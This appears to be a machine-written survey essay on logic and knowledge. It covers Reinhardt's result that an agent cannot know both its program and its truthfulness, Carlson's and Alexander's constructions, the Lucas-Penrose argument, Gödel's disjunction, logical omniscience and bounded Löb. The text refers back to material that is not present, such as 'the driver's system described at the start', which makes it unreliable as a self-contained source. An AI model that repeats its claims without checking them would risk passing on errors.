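The knowledge operator K avoids the paradox of the knower because it applies to sentences rather than to their codes. But an agent that knows its own program knows that it knows exactly the sentences whose codes the program prints, so it can turn every claim about its knowledge into a claim about those codes, which are numbers. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that such an agent cannot also know that its knowledge is true. Later results showed that an agent can have either kind of self-knowledge without the other, which matters for Lucas's argument that minds are not machines.

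### Knowledge as the output of a program

A program is a finite text, so we can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Program e lists φ" means that program e eventually prints the code of φ. This is a Σ1 sentence, because we can check mechanically whether the program has printed the code within a given number of steps.

An agent counts as a machine here if some program lists exactly the sentences it knows. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* describes asking a machine to recite everything it knows in the language of arithmetic with K. It might recite 1 + 1 = 2, and later K(1 + 1 = 2). A machine that recites nothing is trivially truthful, while one that recites every sentence is not truthful. A machine that recites the theorems of PA is truthful but does not know that it is.

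Now take an agent that knows PA and the S4 laws, draws conclusions by modus ponens, and knows nothing false. Suppose that it also has two kinds of self-knowledge, for every sentence φ:

- It knows its program: it knows that Kφ ↔ program e lists φ.
- It knows its truthfulness: it knows that Kφ → φ.

The agent can then reason as follows:

1. K(0 = S0) → 0 = S0. (truthfulness)
2. ¬K(0 = S0). (from 1, since 0 ≠ S0)
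3. K(0 = S0) ↔ program e lists 0 = S0. (its program)
4. Program e does not list 0 = S0. (from 2 and 3)

Line 2 is harmless, and the agent of epistemic arithmetic proves it too. But program e lists everything the agent here knows, so line 4 is the standard consistency statement for that agent's knowledge. If the agent proves line 4, then by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and so it knows something false.

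*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a shorter proof, which does not need the law Kφ → KKφ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ equivalent to "program e does not list δ". Since the agent knows its program, it knows that δ is equivalent to ¬Kδ, and Montague's derivation of a contradiction then applies as before.

### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt conjectured that an agent could know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, as long as it did not know which machine. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. For each formula φ(x), Carlson's agent knows that some program lists exactly the numbers x for which the agent knows φ(x). But it does not know which program does this, just as a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one.

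The agent's theory T contains the S4 laws, PA and the claim that the agent is a machine, along with Kφ for each axiom φ. If we read Kφ as "φ follows from T", the agent is a machine, because a program can list whatever follows from T. It is harder to check that T's axioms are true on this reading. One of them is factivity, which now means that whatever follows from T is true. Inferring this from the truth of T's axioms would be circular, because factivity is one of them.

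Carlson avoids the circle by attaching a time to the agent's knowledge. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2018) explains and simplifies this method. Let K^α mean "the agent knows after time α", where α is an ordinal. We read K^α φ as "φ follows from the axioms that mention only times before α". Factivity at time α then depends only on axioms about earlier times, so we can prove it for each time in turn.

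The dates still have to be removed. Any proof contains only finitely many of them, and Carlson's study of the ordinals shows how to replace late dates with earlier ones in the same pattern. Waiting from time ε0 to ε0·2, or from there to ε0·3, therefore teaches the agent nothing new about what it knew at earlier times. This lets the undated K stand for knowledge at times such as ε0 and ε0·2. Alexander's simpler proof uses times only up to ω², but his agent lacks the law Kφ → KKφ and knows a weaker form of closure.

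Carlson's agent cannot find its number by running programs and comparing their output with its own knowledge, because a comparison of two endless lists never finishes. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that by Rice's theorem, a basic result about computation, no program can pick out all the programs that list exactly what a given agent knows.

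### Knowing which machine one is

Alexander's other agent, first published in 2014, knows its number but not its truthfulness. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, starts with a different set of axioms Σ(n) for each number n. Apart from some technical additions, Σ(n) contains:

1. the S4 laws other than factivity;
2. the axioms of PA, with induction also for formulas that contain K;
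3. Kφ ↔ program n lists φ, for every sentence φ;
4. Kφ, for every φ that is itself an axiom of Σ(n).

For most values of n these axioms are useless. For example, if program n prints nothing, the third group implies that the agent knows nothing, while the fourth implies that it knows PA. We need a number n for which program n lists exactly what follows from Σ(n).

For any n, we can write a program f(n) that searches through all proofs from Σ(n) and prints their conclusions. Since f is computable, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees an n for which programs n and f(n) print the same things. The trick resembles the construction of G. A program can contain instructions for producing its own text, so it can work out its own number and use it in a calculation.

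Fix such an n, and read Kφ as "φ follows from Σ(n)". Alexander then checks that every axiom is true of the ordinary numbers:

- Closure holds because whatever follows from Σ(n) by modus ponens follows from Σ(n).
- The axioms of PA hold, since induction works for any property of the ordinary numbers, including those defined with K.
- The third group holds by the choice of n. The agent knows φ if and only if φ follows from Σ(n), which is so if and only if program n lists φ.
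- The fourth group holds because every axiom follows from itself.
- For Kφ → KKφ, suppose that φ follows from the axioms σ₁, …, σₖ. The agent knows the logical truth that these axioms imply φ, and Σ(n) contains Kσ₁, …, Kσₖ, so Kφ follows by closure.

Since all the axioms are true, factivity holds without being an axiom, as it did in Alexander's theory of trusted axioms. The check therefore avoids the circularity that Carlson had to resolve. The agent cannot carry out the whole check on itself, because that would require defining truth for its own language.

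Alexander's agent has the same limitation as PA. Its formula for its own knowledge satisfies D1, D2 and D3, so by Löb's theorem it knows Kφ → φ only when it already knows φ. *A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) points to a special case in which the agent does know Kφ → φ, because φ is equivalent to Kφ. This adds little to what the agent knows, since such a φ is a Henkin sentence, which it can prove anyway.

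### Agents that know each other's programs

Two agents, A and B, cannot each know the other's program and truthfulness:

1. B knows A's program, and knows that whatever A knows is true.
2. A knows B's program, so A can run it and find out that B knows these things.
3. A knows that B is truthful, so A accepts them.
4. A now knows its own program and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out.

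When agents know both the programs and the truthfulness of other agents, that knowledge has to run in one direction. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, ranks infinitely many agents so that no sequence of them goes down the ranking forever. He constructs truthful agents that all know their own and one another's programs, while each knows the truthfulness only of those below it. In another construction, each agent knows its own truthfulness, and both the truthfulness and the programs of the agents below it. It knows that it and the remaining agents are machines, but not what their programs are.

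An endless downward chain is impossible if the agents know some basic facts about ordinals. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, lets programs stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only programs standing for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. If A knows B's program and knows that B is truthful, A can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that the new program also stands for an ordinal. This ordinal is larger than any that B can name in this way. Each agent in an endless chain could therefore name larger ordinals than the next agent, which is impossible because ordinals cannot decrease for ever. If the agents have no vocabulary for ordinals, some endless chains exist, though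 Alexander's proof does not produce an example.

Alexander uses this result as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. If a designer knows the program of the machine it builds and knows that the machine is truthful, the machine ranks below the designer on Alexander's measure of intelligence, which is based only on the ordinals an agent can name. The argument does not apply if the designer cannot certify that the machine is truthful.

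### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas's argument of 1961 found a second well-known defender in the physicist Roger Penrose, who published a version in 1989. Suppose that a mathematician reasons about herself like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the sentences of arithmetic that I can prove.
2. I can prove only truths, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F's Gödel sentence G is true, and F does not prove it.
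4. I have just followed a proof that G is true, so I can prove G.
5. So I can prove a sentence that F cannot, which contradicts line 1.

The mistake is at line 4. Lines 2 and 3 depend on the supposition in line 1, so she has proved only that if F matches her, then G is true. To prove G outright, she must know that F is consistent. She would know this if she knew that F matches her, but in line 1 she only supposes that it does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same objection.

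The argument does prove Penrose's weaker claim that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm". They might still be using a sound one without being able to know that it is sound.

It can be very hard to see that a system is consistent. In 2018 Koellner gave the example of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so the system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody had proved or refuted the hypothesis, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

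Lucas might say that he has a general method, since Gödel's construction gives a new sentence for every system. Cheng discusses a theorem of Stanisław Krajewski's about such methods. If a mechanical recipe takes the program of any consistent system and returns a sentence that the system does not prove, then the set of all sentences the recipe returns is inconsistent. Call this set A. Some program lists A. If A were consistent, the recipe would turn that program into a sentence outside A, but by definition every sentence it returns is in A.

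Gödel's construction is a recipe of this kind, and it fails because it returns false sentences when applied to inconsistent systems. To get only true sentences from it, Lucas would have to recognise which systems are consistent, and no program can do that in every case. If he can, he is not a machine, but he cannot assume this in an argument meant to prove it.

### Machines that do not know which machines they are

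Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of an article from 1967, rebuilds Lucas's argument so that every assumption is visible. Let S* be everything that follows logically from what I can prove. A contradiction arises if there is a program j for which all of these hold:

- I can prove that program j lists the basic axioms of arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything program j lists is in S*.
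- Program j lists everything in S*.

Lucas rejects the last assumption, that he is a machine. Benacerraf answers that Gödel's theorems show only that the assumptions cannot all be true, so we may reject either of the others instead. He concludes that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". Such a machine can still prove its own consistency under the description "whatever I can prove is consistent". It cannot turn this into a statement about program j, because it does not know that j is its own program. It also could not recognise a copy of itself, even if shown the copy's program. Haim Gaifman defended a similar view in 2000, arguing that if our minds work like computers, we cannot fully grasp how they work.

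Benacerraf worried about his own reconstruction, which assumes that whatever I can prove is true and treats "can prove" as a predicate of sentences. In an appendix he derives a contradiction from these assumptions alone, much as in the paradox of the knower. Reinhardt's version removes this worry by using the operator K instead of a predicate, and Carlson's agent shows that the position Benacerraf described is coherent. Alexander's agent gives another option to mechanists, who think that the mind is a machine. We might one day learn our own program, but we would then no longer know that everything we can prove is true.

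*Satan stultified*, Lucas's (2003) reply to Benacerraf, is probably the best defence of the original argument. Lucas says he offered a way of answering anyone who claims that he is a particular machine, not a proof from fixed premises. When the mechanist names a machine, Lucas asks whether it is consistent. If the mechanist says no, the machine is not a plausible model of Lucas. If the mechanist says yes, Lucas can assert the machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove. The premise that the machine is consistent therefore comes from the mechanist. If the mechanist refuses to name a machine, Lucas calls his position "too empty to be worth holding" and also ω-inconsistent, because the mechanist claims that Lucas is some machine although there is an argument against each particular one.

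The charge of ω-inconsistency fails. For each program, the argument shows that if Lucas knows he is truthful, he does not know that he is that program, but it does not rule out that he is. Carlson's agent knows that it is some machine, and everything it knows is true of the ordinary numbers, so its theory is ω-consistent.

The exchange with the mechanist is harder to answer, because anyone who says "you are this machine" seems committed to the machine's consistency. But Lucas then relies on a premise he has been given. If we gave the machine the same premise as a new axiom, it too could prove its old Gödel sentence, so a fair comparison must give the premise to both or to neither.

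It is still meaningful to say that we are machines but cannot prove which ones. Aldini and colleagues quote a 1972 remark by Gödel that a machine equivalent to our mathematical intuition might exist, and "even be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove the equivalence. Studying the brain might give us good evidence that we run a certain program. If we also trusted our own reasoning, we would then have good evidence that the program is consistent, but not a mathematical proof.

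### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a lecture of 1951. He held that at least one of two things must be true: either no machine can produce exactly the mathematics that the human mind can prove, or there are problems about whole numbers that the human mind can never solve. "The human mind" here means an idealised one, with unlimited time and memory. The argument is short:

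1. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly what the mind can prove.
2. The mind can prove only truths, so F is sound.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, F fails to prove some true sentence φ.
4. So the mind cannot prove φ. It cannot prove ¬φ either, because ¬φ is false.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he had proved either claim. He also anticipated the possibility that Benacerraf later raised. A mind equivalent to a machine would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers were boundless. According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel said that in that case we would not know the machine's exact specification, or would not know that it works correctly. Carlson's agent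 is in the first situation, and Alexander's is in the second.

Koellner asks what can be proved about Gödel's disjunction once its terms are defined exactly. He uses epistemic arithmetic, with K now meaning that the idealised mind can prove something, and adds a truth predicate with Tarski's rules. He doubts that anyone can prove as much as the laws for K in this system require, but grants them because they make the anti-mechanist's task easier. Reinhardt had shown that the system proves the disjunction. Its results differ for three versions of mechanism. In the table, K = Fₑ means that program e lists exactly the sentences of arithmetic that the mind can prove.

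| Version of mechanism | In symbols | Status in the system |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is some machine. | ∃e(K = Fₑ) | consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it is some machine. | K∃e(K = Fₑ) | consistent (Carlson) |
| The mind knows of a particular machine that it is that machine. | ∃eK(K = Fₑ) | refutable (Reinhardt) |

Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose mistook an argument against the last version for an argument against the others. Since the system is consistent with the claim that the mind is a machine, it cannot prove the first half of the disjunction.

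It cannot prove the other half either. If we read K as "it is true that", all the laws for K hold trivially. On this reading the mind knows every truth of arithmetic, so it can solve every problem about whole numbers. Such a mind is not a machine, because no program lists all the truths of arithmetic. The laws for K therefore fit both a mind that is a machine and one that knows every truth of arithmetic, so proving either half requires further assumptions about what the mind can prove.

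### Penrose's new argument

Penrose tried in 1994 to avoid the need for prior knowledge that F is consistent. In outline, his new argument runs:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Let F′ be everything I could prove if I were given "I am F" as an extra premise.
3. I can prove only truths, so if I am F, then F′ is sound, and its Gödel sentence is true.
4. I reached line 3 using only my own reasoning and the premise "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
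5. But a sound system cannot do this, so I am not F.

The system's consistency now follows from the supposition itself, which closes the gap in the older argument. But the premise that I can prove only truths must now cover sentences about what I can prove and what is true. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument therefore needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. The liar paradox and the paradox of the knower arise for such notions.

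Gödel told Wang that if someone could resolve such paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner tests this idea in the system DTK, which combines a theory of truth due to Feferman with laws for K, and in which K can safely be a predicate. Cheng reports that DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but that Penrose's argument fails in it. If both halves of the disjunction are restricted to statements of arithmetic, DTK can neither prove nor refute either of them. Other theories of truth might give a different result, and logicians disagree about which is best.

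## Logical omniscience: agents that know every consequence of what they know

The idealised mind in Gödel's disjunction never runs out of time or memory. Likewise, every agent in the provability model counts as knowing each theorem of its theory, however long the shortest proof is. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and they first noticed it in a different model of knowledge, which contains no proofs.

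### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

In 1962 Hintikka proposed describing a person's knowledge by the possibilities it leaves open. Someone in a windowless room may not know whether it is raining, so she considers both rainy and dry worlds possible. When she goes outside and sees rain, she rules out the dry worlds. In general, a person knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world she considers possible.

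Each of these worlds obeys the laws of logic. If φ is true in all the worlds she considers possible and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is true in all of them too, so she knows ψ. She also knows every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all worlds. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, points out that she knows all this regardless of the length of the sentence or her memory, time and skill.

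If arithmetic is the same in every world, the agent also knows the answer to every calculation. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, considers someone who knows only that Mary's phone number is six times thirty-one squared. Her number is 5766 in every world he considers possible, so by Hintikka's definition he knows that it is 5766, even if he has never done the multiplication and couldn't dial the number.

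The provability model is a special case of Hintikka's. Suppose the worlds an agent considers possible are all the models of its theory T, including the non-standard ones. By Gödel's completeness theorem, T proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. So the agent knows φ in Hintikka's sense if and only if T proves φ.

### Three separate assumptions

Jago lists seven forms of logical omniscience. Three of them are enough to see how the assumptions differ:

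- Valid sentences: the agent knows every sentence that is true by logic alone.
- Known implication: if the agent knows φ and knows φ → ψ, it knows ψ.
- Equivalence: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent and the agent knows one of them, it knows the other.

None of these conditions implies another. The driver's system described at the start satisfies only the condition on known implication. Its single rule is modus ponens, so it knows neither the valid sentence h → h nor ¬¬h, which is equivalent to h. An agent that knows h and all valid sentences, but nothing else, satisfies only the condition on valid sentences. It knows h and h → ¬¬h but not ¬¬h. An agent that knows only h, h → ¬p and the sentences equivalent to either one satisfies only the condition on equivalence. It does not know ¬p.

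An agent is fully logically omniscient if it knows every valid sentence and also knows ψ whenever it knows both φ and φ → ψ. Suppose the agent knows φ, and ψ follows from φ. Then φ → ψ is valid, so the agent knows it and therefore knows ψ. Any T with classical logic satisfies both conditions.

Under a more cautious principle, a person knows whatever they *know* to follow from something else they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* reports that even this remains controversial among epistemologists.

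### A conclusion that nobody could derive in full

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an inference with five short premises. Here s means "the next number after", f is a function of two numbers, and D is any property:

1. f(n, 1) = s1, for every n
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x), for every x
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)), for every n and x
4. D(1)
5. D(x) → D(sx), for every x

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), with ssss1 in place of 5.

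Premises 1 and 2 make f(1, x) equal to 2x. Premise 3 then makes f(2, x) equal to 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger still.

The obvious derivation turns f(5, 5) into the numeral ss…s1 and then uses premise 5 once for every s. Lemmas can shorten this, but Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard textbook system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes his remark that writing one out is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

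Yet the conclusion clearly follows, and a proof that talks about sets takes about a page:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D.
3. By premises 1 and 2, the set of all y for which f(1, y) is in N is inductive. So f(1, y) is in N for every y in N.
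4. Suppose that f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. By premises 1 and 3, the set of all y for which f(sx, y) is in N is inductive, so the same holds for sx.
5. Therefore f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N and has D.

Ketland divided this proof into fourteen lemmas, which the proof assistant Isabelle checked quickly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) report in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that automated provers find the remaining steps in milliseconds once someone supplies the definition of "inductive".

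An agent whose axioms are the five premises and whose rules are those of first-order logic counts as knowing D(f(5, 5)). No physical agent could reach this conclusion by those rules. A person who accepts the premises can know it by reasoning about sets, which the agent's language cannot refer to. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes Boolos's conclusion that no standard first-order system is a satisfactory idealisation of how people recognise logical consequence. The difficulty also depends on the axioms. If the agent had an induction axiom for D, as PA has for every formula in its language, premises 4 and 5 would immediately give "everything has D".

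More ordinary inferences have the same problem. If 100 people live in 99 houses, two of them share a house. Suppose we express "there are 100 people" without numbers, as "there is a person, and another, and another", and so on. Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation of this conclusion then probably takes more than 100 million symbols.

### Too little knowledge and too much

A formal model understates an agent's knowledge because of incompleteness and overstates it because of omniscience. People who accept PA usually also accept Con(PA), but an agent whose theory is PA has no proof of it at all. Boolos's agent, however, counts as knowing D(f(5, 5)) because it has a proof that nothing could ever write down. In Hintikka's terms, the PA agent doesn't know Con(PA) because it considers possible some non-standard models in which Con(PA) is false. It knows too much because every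 world it considers possible obeys all the laws of logic.

Correcting one error leaves the other in place. If we add Con(PA) to the agent's axioms, the agent rules out some non-standard models, but it still knows every consequence of its axioms, and the new axiom adds more consequences. If we instead say that the agent knows only what has a proof of up to a million symbols, it knows much less, but it still doesn't know Con(PA), because PA has no proof of it, however long.

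New axioms make some long proofs shorter. Gödel observed in 1936 that moving from arithmetic of one order to the next shortens infinitely many proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. But the stronger theory will also have theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to reach. If some computable function of a theorem's length limited the length of its shortest proof, a search up to that limit would settle whether any given sentence is a theorem. No mechanical method can do that for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

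### Knowledge as commitment

Hintikka was aware of the problem in 1962 and answered that his K stands for something other than everyday knowledge. If a person says she knows φ but denies knowing ψ, and someone then shows her an argument from φ to ψ that she accepts, it would be irrational for her to persist in the denial. Hintikka called such a combination of statements indefensible, and took Kφ → Kψ to mean that asserting Kφ while denying Kψ is indefensible.

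Jago, developing earlier criticisms by Roderick Chisholm and Max Hocutt, argues that this doesn't work. Some arguments are too long for anyone to follow, and an intuitionist would reject some arguments that classical logic allows. In these cases the logic includes the implication although the person would never accept the argument. Conversely, almost everyone accepts without argument that nothing is both red and green all over, yet Hintikka's logic doesn't imply that everyone knows it. If one stipulates that only logical proofs count, whether or not the person would accept them, the account is correct but trivial. It then states only that Kφ implies Kψ when one can prove ψ from φ, and gives no reason to think that the logic has anything to do with knowledge.

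The trivial version is still useful if we read theorems as what an agent's axioms commit it to. On that reading D(f(5, 5)) is not a problem, because someone who accepts Boolos's premises and denies his conclusion has made a mistake, whether or not she could find a first-order proof of the conclusion. But what an agent is committed to doesn't explain what it does. To predict whether a robot will take the right turning, an engineer needs to know which conclusions it will have reached by then.

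Robert Stalnaker defended the idealisation with a theory of belief. In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, he held that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a person's beliefs depend on which possible worlds she acts as if she might be in, and need not involve sentences. Two equivalent sentences therefore express the same belief, and someone who seems not to know a mathematical truth actually does not know what a certain sentence expresses.

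Stalnaker also allowed one person to have several separate systems of belief. A driver may think of his truck's height when loading it and of the tunnel's limit when reading a map, without ever combining the two. Each system is closed under logic, but the driver's beliefs as a whole are not, and deduction merges separate systems. This account explains many ordinary failures to draw conclusions better than it explains Boolos's inference. A student may have all five premises in mind at once, understand every symbol in them, and still need a proof. What the conclusion expresses follows from the meanings of its symbols, so if she knows those meanings within one system of belief, she should already know what it expresses. Stalnaker would have to say that her knowledge is divided even when she is considering all of it at once.

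### Stored sentences

Haas thought the possible-worlds approach was on the wrong track because it describes beliefs without describing the reasoning that produces them. He proposed that an agent believes exactly the sentences stored in its memory, as a computer program might, and adds new ones when it has a reason to. Suppose John knows that Mary's number is 5766 and that Bill has the same number. If John wants to know Bill's number, he will infer it. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that every set can be put into a special kind of order, but a mathematics teacher can't assume that students who believe the axiom will infer this. Most students need someone to show them the proof.

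In 1986 Kurt Konolige developed a more systematic version. His agents believe whatever they can derive from a stock of basic sentences, using rules that may be incomplete. Examples include the driver's system and agents whose rules handle "and" and "if" but not quantifiers.

Incomplete rules limit which conclusions an agent can reach, but not how many steps it can take to reach them. An agent that has only modus ponens and the sentences D(1), D(1) → D(2), D(2) → D(3) and so on believes D(n) for every n, including n = f(5, 5). Counting only sentences already in memory as beliefs avoids this but excludes too much. Someone who has stored "it is cold and wet" may then not believe that it is wet and cold. People also know many things they have never put into words, for instance that no elephant is smaller than a teaspoon.

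### Awareness and grasping

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added awareness to Hintikka's possible-worlds model of knowledge. An agent knows φ implicitly if φ is true in every world it considers possible, and explicitly if it is also aware of φ. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman reading a cookbook. She knows the colour of her phone implicitly, but explicitly only when something makes her think of it.

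They also give a case where the filter fails. Two students sit a geometry exam with the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned the three facts that the proof requires, so both know the answer implicitly. During the exam, one isn't aware of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so she can't complete the proof. But the question has made her aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees", so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she knows it explicitly.

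Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat worlds as indistinguishable for an agent if they differ only in things the agent is unaware of. Explicit knowledge must then hold across these worlds too, so the student no longer has explicit knowledge. They set aside the case of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to consider. She lacks computing time, as does Boolos's agent.

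Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, use a similar filter based on what a sentence is about. In an example they adapt from Stalnaker, William III of England had a view on whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p and p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) are logically equivalent, but William could consider only p. In their logic, an agent who doesn't grasp φ's topic is ignorant whether φ is true, even when φ is a logical truth.

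This removes closure under equivalence, but only when the equivalent sentence introduces a new topic. A compound sentence has the combined topics of its parts, so an agent who grasps p and q grasps every sentence built from them. If such a sentence is a logical truth, the agent does not count as ignorant of it, however long it would take to check.

### Impossible worlds

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind about the source of the problem. He thought that people who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know may have to consider worlds that only look possible. Someone who has not tried to factor 2047 may consider a world in which it is prime, although 2047 is 23 × 89. She does not know that 2047 is not prime, because it is prime in one of the worlds she considers.

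In the simplest version, each impossible world has its own list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. The list may contain p ∧ q without p, or both p and ¬p. This makes it easy to describe any failure of reasoning, but hard to explain why people reason as well as they do.

Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions were too subtle for an ordinary reasoner to notice. He treated a world as an urn from which two players draw objects. To test "for every x there is a y such that…", one player draws an x and the other then tries to draw a suitable y. A sentence with quantifiers nested three deep requires up to three draws. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn never change. In one of Hintikka's impossible worlds, some objects might become unavailable at the fourth draw, so a reasoner who considers only sentences of depth three couldn't tell it from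 an ordinary world.

Jago thinks this response also fails, partly because changing the contents of the urn affects only quantifiers. "And", "or" and "not" behave as usual, so the agent still knows every truth of propositional logic, however long.

### Algorithms, clocks and budgets

Another approach defines what an agent knows as what it can compute. In a model of algorithmic knowledge, the agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each sentence, and it knows φ if the answer is "Yes". Cryptographers need such a model to describe an eavesdropper who has a large number but can't find its factors. Her algorithm might try every possible divisor up to a million and return "?" if none works. The main weakness is that what the agent knows depends entirely on which algorithm the modeller chooses. If the algorithm searches through all possible proofs without a time limit, the agent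 is omniscient again.

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* reviews a theorem about how much these models can describe. For any finite set of sentences, there is a model with stored sentences, one with awareness, one with impossible worlds and one with an algorithm in which the agent knows exactly that set. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds possible. It then knows every sentence implicitly, because no world provides a counterexample, and it explicitly knows only the sentences it is aware of. So no law of knowledge holds in all these models, not even the law that an agent who knows φ ∧ ψ knows φ.

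The approaches differ if the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world. An agent with stored sentences can still explicitly know two sentences that contradict each other, but an agent with awareness can't, since no possible world makes both true. Halpern and Pucella therefore recommend choosing a model to suit the application.

Unlike these models, step logic describes how an agent's knowledge grows as it thinks. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis introduced it in 1990. In step logic, a clock advances with each round of inference. At step 0 the driver has h, h → ¬p and ¬p → a. At step 1 he adds ¬p, and at step 2 he adds a, "the truck needs another route". If he reaches the tunnel at step 1, he doesn't yet know that the truck needs another route. Since he can look up the time and his current beliefs, he can also know that he has not yet reached a particular conclusion.

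How much the agent knows at a given time depends on what counts as one step. If the agent applies all its rules to all its sentences at every step, the number of sentences soon becomes unmanageable. With the single rule "from A and B, infer A ∧ B", ten sentences become more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ after ten steps. If the rules are complete, the agent will reach each consequence at some step, so dividing its reasoning into steps only delays omniscience.

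Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, instead model the resources an agent needs to obtain evidence. A robot exploring a network of rooms uses battery power on each corridor, and their logic has formulas that express what it can find out with a given amount of power. Evidence for a claim also supports every weaker claim, so once the robot has a piece of evidence, it needs no more power to know all the consequences. They allow logical truths to require resources, because some mathematical proofs are hard. But the model represents each claim by the set of states in which it is true, and every logical truth is true in all states, so "It is raining or it is not" requires as many resources as the hardest theorem of logic.

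### Whether a knowledge claim comes with a short proof

In 2006 Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for logics of knowledge. A logic passes if, whenever it proves that the agent knows φ, there is a proof of φ whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the claim that the agent knows φ.

S4 fails this test if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right. It proves Kφ for each of its theorems φ, and Kφ is only one symbol longer than φ, but according to the conjecture, some of these theorems have no proofs of polynomial length. The logic of proofs passes because its knowledge claims have the form t:φ, where t records how someone could assemble a proof of φ. A claim to know a theorem that is hard to prove therefore has to be long as well. If we extended this logic to Boolos's inference, a claim to know D(f(5, 5)) by first-order reasoning would be too long to write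 down.

The test applies to claims about knowledge and doesn't limit the agent. In the logic of proofs, every theorem still has some t, and the test doesn't cover how the agent would find it. A polynomial bound can also be far too large in practice. Still, of these repairs, this one comes closest to addressing what seems wrong with Boolos's agent, which is that we can say in one line that it knows something whose proof no one could ever produce.

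### Limited agents and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem assumes that an agent can use proofs of any length. Such an agent can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch explains why it is an open question whether the theorem also applies to a program that only looks for proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The program may satisfy "if I have a *short* proof of φ, then φ", but Löb's theorem requires the same conditional for proofs of every length.

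Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for limited proofs. Write □⟨m⟩φ for "φ has a proof in T of at most m symbols". The theorem has these parameters:

- p[k] is a formula about a number k, and so gives a series of sentences p[1], p[2], p[3] and so on.
- f(k) is the length limit for proofs of p[k]. It must be computable and increase with k.
- k₁ is the number beyond which the agent trusts its proofs.

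Suppose that T proves

for every k > k₁, □⟨f(k)⟩p[k] → p[k]

Then there is a number k̂ such that T proves p[k] for every k > k̂, in a single general theorem.

The limit f(k) must grow fast enough to eventually exceed e(c × log k) for every constant c, where e(m) is the length that T needs to verify a proof of m symbols. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k digits. In ordinary systems e(m) grows no faster than some power of m, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

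For f(k) = k, the idea of the proof is to use a much smaller limit, g(k) = (log k)², for a self-referential sentence:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] for which T proves, for every k, ψ[k] ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩ψ[k] → p[k]).
2. Suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Verifying it gives a proof of □⟨g(k)⟩ψ[k] with at most e(g(k)) symbols. Together they give a proof of p[k], which for large k has fewer than k symbols.
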